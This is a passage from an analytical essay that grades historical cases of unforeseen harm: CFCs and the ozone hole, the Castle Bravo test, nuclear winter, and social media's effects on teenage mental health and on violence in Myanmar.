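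CFCs probably saved many lives in kitchens. After the Second World War, manufacturers also put them into spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and by 1974 world production of the two main compounds had passed 800,000 tonnes a year. CFCs are safe to breathe because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up. Tests on animals in a sealed room could not have revealed a hazard that begins decades after the gas is released.

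### Lovelock's "no conceivable hazard"

The English chemist James Lovelock was the first to find CFCs in open air. In 1957 he had invented the electron capture detector, which can detect some chlorine compounds at a few parts per trillion. Around 1970 he used it to measure CFCs in the summer haze in western Ireland. Only people make CFCs, so he hoped they would show whether the haze came from cities. The haze contained them, but so did the clean air off the Atlantic. Britain's research council turned down his request for money to investigate further, so he took a home-made instrument aboard the research ship *Shackleton* in 1971 and measured the air all the way to the Antarctic. Every sample contained CFC-11, at around 50 parts per trillion.

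Lovelock thought CFCs would be useful for tracing winds and ocean currents. His 1973 paper in *Nature* said that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard", a sentence he later counted among his greatest blunders. The claim was reasonable as far as toxicity at such concentrations was concerned, but he had considered only whether the gases were harmful where he found them, not where they would go next.

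### How chlorine destroys ozone

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's early results in 1972 and wondered what eventually happens to the gas. The amount in the air was close to the total that factories had ever made, so nothing was removing it quickly. In 1973 he gave the question to Mario Molina, who had just joined his group. They checked the usual ways in which the lower atmosphere cleans itself. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, do not react with the common oxidants and do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground. The only important sink Molina and Rowland could find was high in the stratosphere, where short-wave ultraviolet light breaks the molecule and frees a chlorine atom:

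CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

Ozone (O₃) is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and the ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. A free chlorine atom attacks it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two equations and cancelling what appears on both sides gives O + O₃ → 2 O₂. The cycle removes one ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have formed another. The chlorine atom is a catalyst, so it comes out unchanged and can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. A gas at parts per trillion can therefore affect a layer that contains thousands of times as much ozone.

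Molina and Rowland argued in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs deplete ozone, and *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) credits them with proposing it first. Other researchers had already worked out parts of the idea. Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone catalytically, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described the chlorine cycle in 1973 while considering rocket exhaust and volcanoes. Stolarski and Cicerone had not found a large source of chlorine in the stratosphere, and Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as one.

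Later that year Rowland and Molina estimated that continued production would eventually remove 7 to 13 percent of the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, all before anyone had measured a loss. Between 1979 and 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. The use of CFCs outside spray cans kept growing, and by 1987 production was back near its 1974 level.

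### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to under 200 in 1984. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. No model had predicted anything like this loss, which was greatest at an altitude where the two-step cycle described above hardly works because there are few loose oxygen atoms.

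The models covered reactions between gases. In the gas phase, most chlorine in the stratosphere soon ends up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), neither of which attacks ozone, and the two barely react with each other. Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed in 1986 that they do react on the surfaces of cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Such clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter, when the temperature falls to about −78°C or below. A ring of wind called the polar vortex keeps the cold air in place, and molecular chlorine (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in September, it splits the chlorine into atoms all at once. Two ClO molecules can then combine, and sunlight breaks the pair apart and frees the chlorine again, so this second cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. Within weeks, most of the ozone between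 about 12 and 20 kilometres is gone. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the vortex from southern Chile and measured lower ozone where ClO was higher, which confirmed the chemistry.

NASA's satellite software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had ever recorded one that low, but it kept them. The popular story that the satellite had seen the hole years earlier and the software threw the readings away as errors is therefore mostly wrong. Richard McPeters, one of the NASA scientists, recalled that in July 1984 the team noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica. They suspected the satellite because the ground instrument at the South Pole was reporting about 300 units, but the South Pole readings turned out to be wrong. By the end of 1984 the team had submitted a summary of its results to a conference to be held the following August, and Farman's paper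 came out first. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also presented low readings from Syowa station in 1984, though he had only one year of them and few people noticed.

NASA's quality checks delayed its detection of the ozone hole by months rather than years. The British were slow too, because Farman distrusted his old instrument and waited for a replacement to confirm the trend. He could recognise the change only because his institute had taken the same routine ozone measurement every year since 1957.

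### The treaty and the recovery

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying and scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Every country has ratified the protocol. Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected it to work as well as it has.

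The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering far more slowly, because CFCs already in the air last for 50 to 100 years. The United Nations sponsors a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next edition is already on NOAA's website as *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

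A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes Paul Newman's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine levels had still been at their 2000 peak.

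The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6 percent and calculates that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Even before this study, the date when chlorine and bromine were expected to return to pre-1980 levels had moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 one, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Better modelling accounts for part of that change and unexpected emissions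 for the rest.

### How bad it could have been

Newman and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had ever regulated CFCs. Their model linked chemistry to winds and temperature, so ozone loss cooled the stratosphere and the cooling in turn changed the chemistry. They let ozone-depleting substances grow by 3 percent a year and ran the model to 2065. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. Ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern summer. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years because the air had become cold enough for the ozone-destroying reactions on clouds that now happen only near the poles.

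Stolarski, a co-author, told Live Science's *Earth’s Future* that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct" and that the team had not expected the tropical collapse. The study also assumes growth of 3 percent a year, a fifteenfold increase over ninety years, with nobody reacting to worsening sunburn or an ozone hole over Antarctica. This is unlikely, so the study is better read as a measure of what CFCs could do than as a forecast of what would have happened.

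The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the treaty and its amendments will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2101. About one in seven of the world's melanoma deaths is American. If that share held for all skin cancers, the treaty and its amendments would prevent around 16 million deaths worldwide. That would exceed the threshold for catastrophic harm, even without counting damage to crops or sea life.

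The actual harm is much smaller. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that, under the strengthened treaty, the increase in skin cancers in the United States and north-west Europe would peak at almost 10 percent around 2060. Skin cancer kills roughly 125,000 people a year worldwide. If ozone loss raised that number by an average of only 2 percent over fifty years, it would cause about 125,000 extra deaths, so the ozone case probably just qualifies as serious harm.

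Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his prize lecture that if industry had built its refrigerants around bromine instead of chlorine, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone 50 to 100 times as effectively as chlorine. Even its more stable compounds break apart easily in sunlight, so bromine stays active and doesn't need polar clouds to destroy ozone. Since nobody had thought about the effects of either element on the stratosphere before 1974, Crutzen concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky".

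He may have overstated how close industry came to using bromine instead of chlorine, since bromine costs more and many of its compounds break down before they reach the stratosphere. But nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, and some bromine compounds are durable enough to reach it, including the halons, which firms sold for fire extinguishers and occasionally as refrigerants. Bromine was not scarce either. Leaded gasoline contained a bromine compound that cleared lead out of the engine, and by 1934 Ethyl and Dow were extracting bromine from seawater to make it.

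### Castle Bravo

Unlike the makers of CFCs, the makers of nuclear weapons meant them to be destructive, and thought early about effects beyond the target. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not, but the weapons still had effects that the physicists had not expected.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons, meaning the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT. They got 15, about a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 was there to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Lithium-7 made up about 60 percent of the lithium, and the designers treated it as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron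 can break lithium-7 apart:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction produces helium, tritium and a neutron that can react again. The bomb therefore had far more tritium than planned, which fuelled extra fusion. That fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium in the casing.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls more than 150 kilometres away, where it exposed over 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen before ships and aircraft evacuated them. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died that September. The unexpected yield was only part of the cause. The commanders also went ahead with the test despite knowing hours beforehand that some of the winds had turned towards the islands.

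The Bravo test killed far too few people to count as a serious harm by itself. Fallout from all atmospheric tests may qualify, since International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated in 1991 that it would cause 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000. That estimate assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at tiny doses, which nobody can check directly. But American officials had begun studying worldwide fallout in 1949, so people had looked for this hazard.

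### From dust to smoke

Scientists did examine whether a nuclear war could change the climate, but for decades they focused on dust. A 1966 RAND Corporation memorandum by E. S. Batten dealt mainly with dust from the explosions, and added that large fires might alter local weather. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences found that in a 10,000-megaton war, nitrogen oxides from the fireballs could destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere, an idea that came directly from the research on ozone. On climate, it compared the dust to that from a large volcanic eruption and expected only slight cooling. It did not calculate the effect of smoke.

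Crutzen discovered the effect of smoke more or less by accident. The Swedish journal *Ambio* asked him to write about nuclear war and ozone, and while he and John Birks were working on the article they realised that burning forests, cities and oil would produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of smoke. Their article, *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), estimated that the smoke could cut midday sunlight at the ground by a factor of between 2 and 150. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published calculations of the resulting temperatures in *Science* in December 1983. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war cooled continental interiors to between −15 and −25°C within weeks. Turco called this "nuclear winter".

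Smoke has a larger effect than dust because soot is black and absorbs sunlight. Dust scatters much of the sunlight that hits it, and part of that light still reaches the ground. The sunlight that soot absorbs heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot up with it. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but almost no rain forms in the stratosphere, so soot that gets there can stay for years.

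The 1983 model treated the planet as a single column of air with no oceans and no seasons. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986 and found a milder and shorter cooling, which they thought was more like autumn. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues again supported the stronger version, using models that followed the soot higher into the stratosphere. They found that the cooling was weaker in the first weeks than in the 1983 paper but lasted about ten years.

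### How many would starve

The most widely cited estimates of famine come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and compared the remaining food with what each country needs. They assumed that international food trade would stop.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food after two years |
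|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 5.3 billion |

If these figures are right, even the smallest war would quickly cause a catastrophe. Governments would no doubt lower the toll by rationing food and planting hardier crops, but the model also leaves out civil disorder and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise it. In 2025, Yuning Shi and colleagues simulated maize alone at more than 38,000 locations. World production fell by 7 percent in the smallest war and by 80 percent in the largest. Hot soot also destroys ozone, and the extra ultraviolet light this lets through raised the loss in the largest war to 87 percent.

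The weakest step comes before any of this, in the estimate of soot. It is a product of four numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises above the rain

If 100 bombs of Hiroshima's size each burned 13 square kilometres, with 200,000 tonnes of fuel on each square kilometre, 260 million tonnes of fuel would burn. If 2 percent of that became soot and four-fifths of the soot rose above the rain, about 4 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere, close to Xia's smallest case. If there were a tenth as much fuel and only 8 percent of the soot rose that high, the amount would fall to about 40,000 tonnes, and the effect on the climate would almost disappear.

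Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, argued in 2018 that the second result is roughly right. They simulated the fires instead of assuming a total amount of soot, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that Reisner's team had modelled a thinly built suburb of Atlanta, not a dense South Asian city, and had stopped the fire simulation too early. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that sparse fuel produced little cooling, while dense fuel produced results closer to Robock's, although the cooling faded after about four years.

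Evidence from real fires doesn't settle whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945 and Nagasaki did not. The oil wells that burned in Kuwait in 1991 produced a lot of soot, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere, contrary to some of Sagan's warnings. But in 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere, where the sun heated it and it climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres, as the theory requires. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain from explosions to crop failure and found large uncertainties at every step. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists will report in 2027.

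The Los Alamos work covers only a small regional war. A war between the United States and Russia would burn far more cities, some of them dense, so a severe nuclear winter after such a war is quite likely. The famine figures for a war with 100 small weapons, however, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Grading the cases

As with asbestos and lead, each hazard gets two grades.

| Hazard | Early grade | Later grade |
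|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss from CFCs | A (1950) | C (1975) |
| The Antarctic ozone hole | A (1975) | B (1983) |
| Nuclear winter | A (1945) | B (1965) |

The grade of A for CFCs in 1950 is disputable. Sydney Chapman had explained the ozone layer in 1930, the year of Midgley's candle demonstration, and in 1934 he suggested that astronomers might use a chemical to open a temporary hole in it. That same year two Cambridge chemists, Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville, published experiments in which chlorine and light destroyed ozone. A very imaginative chemist could have connected these facts by 1950, but Lovelock had not yet built the detector needed to measure CFCs in the open air, and nobody knew the reaction rates well enough to calculate a loss of ozone. Both obstacles had largely gone by the late 1960s, so CFCs were a grade B hazard for a few years before Molina and Rowland investigated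 them. Factories made well over half of all CFCs after the 1974 warning, so surprise does not excuse the harm from those.

The ozone hole was a second surprise. Scientists in 1975 were already looking hard for effects of chlorine on ozone, but they missed the largest one because they had not considered clouds. By 1983, satellites had mapped the polar clouds, chemists had seen chlorine nitrate react on the walls of their glassware, and Farman had several years of falling ozone readings in his files.

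The early A for nuclear winter is generous. In 1945 no one had a model that could estimate the cooling, and no country had enough bombs to burn a hundred cities. By 1965 there were more than 30,000 warheads and workable models of how sunlight heats the air. The idea that smoke could block the sun needed no new science, since smoke from Canadian forest fires had turned the sun blue over Britain in 1950. Researchers could have found the effect at least fifteen years before they did. Nuclear winter is a hazard that has not occurred, so it cannot count as a case of serious harm, and if Reisner is right, the prediction that a small nuclear war would cause it is wrong.

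Listening to critics would not have helped at first in either case, because there were none. The law professor's survey *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists newly identified mechanisms among the risks that are hardest for societies to manage. People uncovered these two while working for other purposes: measuring haze, keeping a weather record or writing an article about ozone.

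## Is social media a case of unforeseen harm?

Among the technologies usually cited as causing unforeseen harm, such as asbestos, social media is the only one whose harm is still disputed. Psychologists disagree about whether Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have damaged young people's mental health on a large scale. Serious harm is somewhat more likely than not. Facebook's first users had no specific warning of it, but most of today's users joined after researchers, and later the companies, had evidence of it.

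### What happens when people join or quit

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and added other American colleges in batches over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They took more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that students across the country had been answering since 2000, and compared colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student down about three places in a group of 100 ranked by mental health. They estimated that this was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and thought the most likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

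The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed at the same pace everywhere, which is debatable because selective universities got the site first. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Facebook in those years had no feed and no general photo sharing, so the result is good evidence about the early site but weaker evidence about Instagram or TikTok.

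In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott of Stanford and his colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they gained about an hour a day. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two much larger experiments, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, with about 35,000 people in all, from the weeks before the 2020 election. In each, one group deactivated for six weeks and a control group for only the first week. In the six-week groups, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Women under 25 seem to account for most of the Instagram effect, although the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

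Reviewers who pool such trials disagree. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues combined 32 of them in 2025 and found an average gain of 0.17 standard deviations. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments a year earlier and found an effect close to zero. Many of the trials are small and last a week or two, and participants know which group they are in, so the two large experiments deserve more weight than either average. But both tested adults, while the public argument is mostly about children aged 10 to 15.

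### Haidt and his critics

Most of the evidence on children is correlational. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known analysis in 2019, using surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. The results of such an analysis depend on which questions researchers use to measure well-being and technology use, and on what they control for. Orben and Przybylski therefore listed every defensible combination of these choices, which came to hundreds of millions for the British survey alone, and ran tens of thousands of them. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, and in one American survey its link with low well-being was about as strong as that of eating potatoes.

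Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, draws the opposite conclusion in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. He argues that phones replaced play at the center of childhood between 2010 and 2015, reducing children's sleep, attention and time with friends. Emergency visits for self-harm among American girls aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled after 2010, and anxiety and depression rose at about the same time in several other English-speaking countries. He thinks no other explanation fits the timing, the countries affected and the sharper rise among girls. He and Jean Twenge also object that Orben and Przybylski lumped social media together with television and gaming, and boys with girls. When they and their colleagues reran the analysis in 2022 for girls and social media alone, the correlation was several times larger.

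Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that Haidt mistakes correlation for cause. She says studies that follow the same children over time tend to find that unhappiness leads teenagers to go online more, rather than being caused by it. Other critics note that American doctors began to screen teenage girls for depression more widely after 2011, which alone would raise recorded rates, and that teenage suicide did not rise in much of Europe.

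Haidt and the sceptics also disagree about what an experiment on individuals can test. Haidt says that a girl who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay on it, so a trial may miss most of the benefit of everyone quitting together. He has some support from a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, which found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. That is good evidence that many users feel trapped, though it doesn't measure their mental health. The sceptics can fairly answer that if trials on individuals can't detect a harm, they can't rule it out either, and that the burden of proof is on Haidt. Haidt has replied that parents should decide on the balance of evidence, as in a civil court, because waiting for proof could allow serious harm.

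The two sides have moved closer than their exchanges suggest. Orben and colleagues reported in 2022 that British girls who used social media more at ages 11 to 13 were less satisfied with life a year later, and that girls who were less satisfied with life later used social media more. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and Jay Van Bavel led a panel of more than 120 researchers that judged 26 claims from the debate. Over 90 percent accepted that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use goes with poor sleep and attention problems. They also agreed that the evidence for age limits is preliminary. In the *World Happiness Report 2026* Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch still argue that the harm is large enough to show up in national statistics, and most of the sceptics disagree with them on this point.

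### Small effects on billions of people

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is too small for most users to notice, but Facebook alone has about 3 billion users. If 5 percent of them would be depressed anyway, and using the site lowers everyone's mood by 0.05 standard deviations, the share who are depressed would rise to about 5.5 percent, assuming mood is normally distributed. That is some 16 million more people. Health economists count a year of mild depression as a loss of roughly 0.15 of a healthy year, so the total loss would be about 2.3 million healthy years annually. If each premature death loses 30 healthy years, the threshold for serious harm of 100,000 deaths equals 3 million healthy years, which Facebook would pass in about 16 months.

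The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a six-week effect on American adults lasts for years and holds in Nigeria and Indonesia. The true figure could be zero, or several times higher if children are more sensitive. But the calculation does show that the effect can be tiny and the harm still serious, which much of the debate overlooks.

### Myanmar

There is little evidence from the United States that social media's worst harm is political, though many people expected it to be. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) used the same deactivation experiments and found little or no effect on people's political views, their dislike of the other party or beliefs about election fraud.

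Myanmar is a much stronger case. Cheap mobile phones arrived there in 2014, and most new users did little online outside Facebook. In August 2017 the army began killing Rohingya Muslims and burning their villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hatred and called the company's response slow and ineffective. Army officers had posted anti-Muslim propaganda on pages they ran disguised as fan sites for pop stars. Facebook agreed that year that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

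People who knew Myanmar had warned Facebook. The journalist Aela Callan met a senior executive of the company in November 2013 about hate speech there. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters in 2015 that the site could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. According to Reuters, the company had two Burmese-speaking moderators at the time.

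These warnings named the harm, the victims and the mechanism, so Myanmar is a clear grade C. It is much harder to say how much of the killing was due to Facebook. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades and had driven out some 200,000 in 1978, long before Facebook existed. The mission did not try to estimate Facebook's share, and nobody has since produced a convincing figure.

### What people predicted

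The earliest warning about mental health came from HomeNet, a study at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave computers and internet connections to 73 households in Pittsburgh and followed 169 people for their first one or two years online. In 1998 they reported that heavier internet users talked less with their families, had smaller social circles and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. They suggested that weak online ties were displacing strong ones. The finding made the front page of the *New York Times*.

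"Internet Paradox Revisited" (2002) followed up the same families and found that most of the harmful effects had faded. In a second sample, people who had recently bought a computer or a television generally benefited from going online, extroverts more than introverts. The best-known warning from before Facebook existed therefore hardly counts as foresight. It was about email and chat rooms, it blamed a different mechanism, and Kraut and his colleagues had largely withdrawn it before Facebook launched.

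Specific warnings came later. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors to look out for "Facebook depression" in teenagers who felt they did not measure up to their friends. In 2012 Hui-Tzu Chou and Nicholas Edge found that students who had used Facebook for longer were more likely to think others were happier than themselves. Ethan Kross and colleagues texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks and reported in 2013 that the more they had used Facebook, the worse they felt at the next message. The studies were small, but they identified the harm and a plausible mechanism. By then Facebook had passed a billion users, while Instagram was still small.

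### What the companies found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. But in the underlying survey, that figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and on most other problems more struggling teenagers said that Instagram helped than said that it hurt. Such surveys are weak evidence of what causes teenagers' troubles, because they record only what the teenagers believe.

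Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a better study, called Project Mercury. Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with the survey firm Nielsen to have people stop using Facebook for a week. According to the plaintiffs, people who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the results. One employee worried that the company would look like tobacco firms that had hidden their research. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed.

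Meta was not decades ahead of public science, as DuPont was with PFAS. Allcott's first experiment, which had a similar design and result, was circulating as a working paper in 2019. The documents are better evidence of indifference than of secret knowledge, and Grey and Segerie classify Instagram as a case of indifference. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) quotes Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, who testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety in designing its products.

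### Verdicts, settlements and age limits

American plaintiffs have filed thousands of lawsuits claiming that social media is addictive by design. Judges chose a few as "bellwethers", or test cases, to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who said she started using social media at six, brought the first of these to reach a verdict. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube negligently and acted with malice. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that the jury split 10 to 2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta has appealed.

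Also in March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law thousands of times, with penalties of $375 million. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the judge added $567 million in August and ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Later that month, Meta settled with most of the other states for about $17 billion and agreed to daily time limits for children.

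The next test cases ended without verdicts. A trial set for July never opened, because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff, who then dropped the case against Meta. By early November all four companies had settled with two more teenagers, before opening statements in the teenagers' joint trial. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, says in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but that because juries dislike them, they are settling even cases they might win. Another law professor, Carolina Rossini, points out that a settlement is not an admission of liability.

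The K.G.M. verdict is limited evidence that social media harms teenagers in general. She had to prove only that the products were more likely than not a "substantial factor" in her harm, which is the standard of proof in a civil case. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* adds that jurors had to ignore the content of what she saw, because federal law protects companies from liability for what users post. Meta blamed her troubled home life. A jury can reasonably decide that compulsive use made one person worse even if the average effect on teenagers is zero. Lawyers also choose which clients to put forward, so a win for one of them doesn't show how many others were hurt.

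The finding on foreseeability is also limited to what a reasonable company should have known while K.G.M. was growing up, mostly in the 2010s. It does not cover 2004. *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that YouTube's lawyers argued there was not enough evidence that the company believed its service was harming young people. The trials have been most useful to researchers for the documents they made public.

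Governments are restricting children's use of social media before researchers have settled whether it harms them. Australia banned it for under-16s in December 2025. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Britain announced plans in June for a ban for under-16s, and Greece passed one for under-15s in October, as Dent (2026) reports in *Greece enacts social media ban for kids under 15*. But Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that more governments prefer rules on safer design to outright bans. The laws are evidence of public worry, but they could also settle part of the dispute. If the bans actually lead whole age groups to leave social media together, researchers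 can test Haidt's claim about collective effects.

### A panic for every new medium

Orben has argued since 2020 that societies go through a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Worries about comics, television and video games followed. In Orben's account, a new medium becomes popular with the young, parents and politicians become alarmed, and governments ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last medium, and the public moves on to the next one before they have good evidence.

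This is a good reason to discount public alarm, because people would probably have worried about social media whether or not it was harmful. A vague warning about screens also can't count as foresight, because somebody issues one every time a new medium appears. But the argument does little to settle whether the harm is real. Orben's own complaint is that research comes too late to be useful, which would be just as serious a problem if the new medium were dangerous.

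Haidt replies that social media differs from radio because a child carries it everywhere, it shows her what her friends think of her, and its makers constantly run experiments to keep her watching. These points are true, but critics of television also thought it was unlike anything before it. A better reply is to compare studies that tested television and social media in similar ways. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied the staggered arrival of television in American cities in the 1940s and 1950s and found that it did not harm children's later test scores, and may have raised them slightly. Braghieri and colleagues applied similar reasoning to Facebook and did find harm. The comparison is loose because the studies measured different outcomes, but it suggests that such methods don't simply confirm whatever people fear.

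### Grading social media

Mental health and Myanmar are graded separately below. The last column is a rough judgement of the chance that the harm caused by social media reached the threshold for serious harm.

| Harm | Early grade | Later grade | Chance that it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | B (2008) | C (2015) | 60% |
| Violence in Myanmar | C (2015) | C (2017) | 20% |

When Facebook reached 100 million users in 2008, nobody had published a specific and credible warning about its effect on mental health. But the company could have randomised which colleges got the site first, and the health survey that Braghieri and colleagues later used was already under way. The 2008 case is therefore grade B, with about 70 percent confidence, though readers who give HomeNet more weight may prefer C. The later grade of C is more certain, at around 90 percent, because by 2015 several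 teams had named the harm and its likely mechanism.

Together, the two judgements about mental health give about a 40 percent chance that social media was both seriously harmful and a surprise in the strict sense. Social media is therefore a poor lead example for the argument that new technologies bring unforeseen harm, even though it is the only example on the list that resembles AI. If the harm is real, most of it probably came after 2015, when the evidence had already been published and well over a billion people had yet to join.

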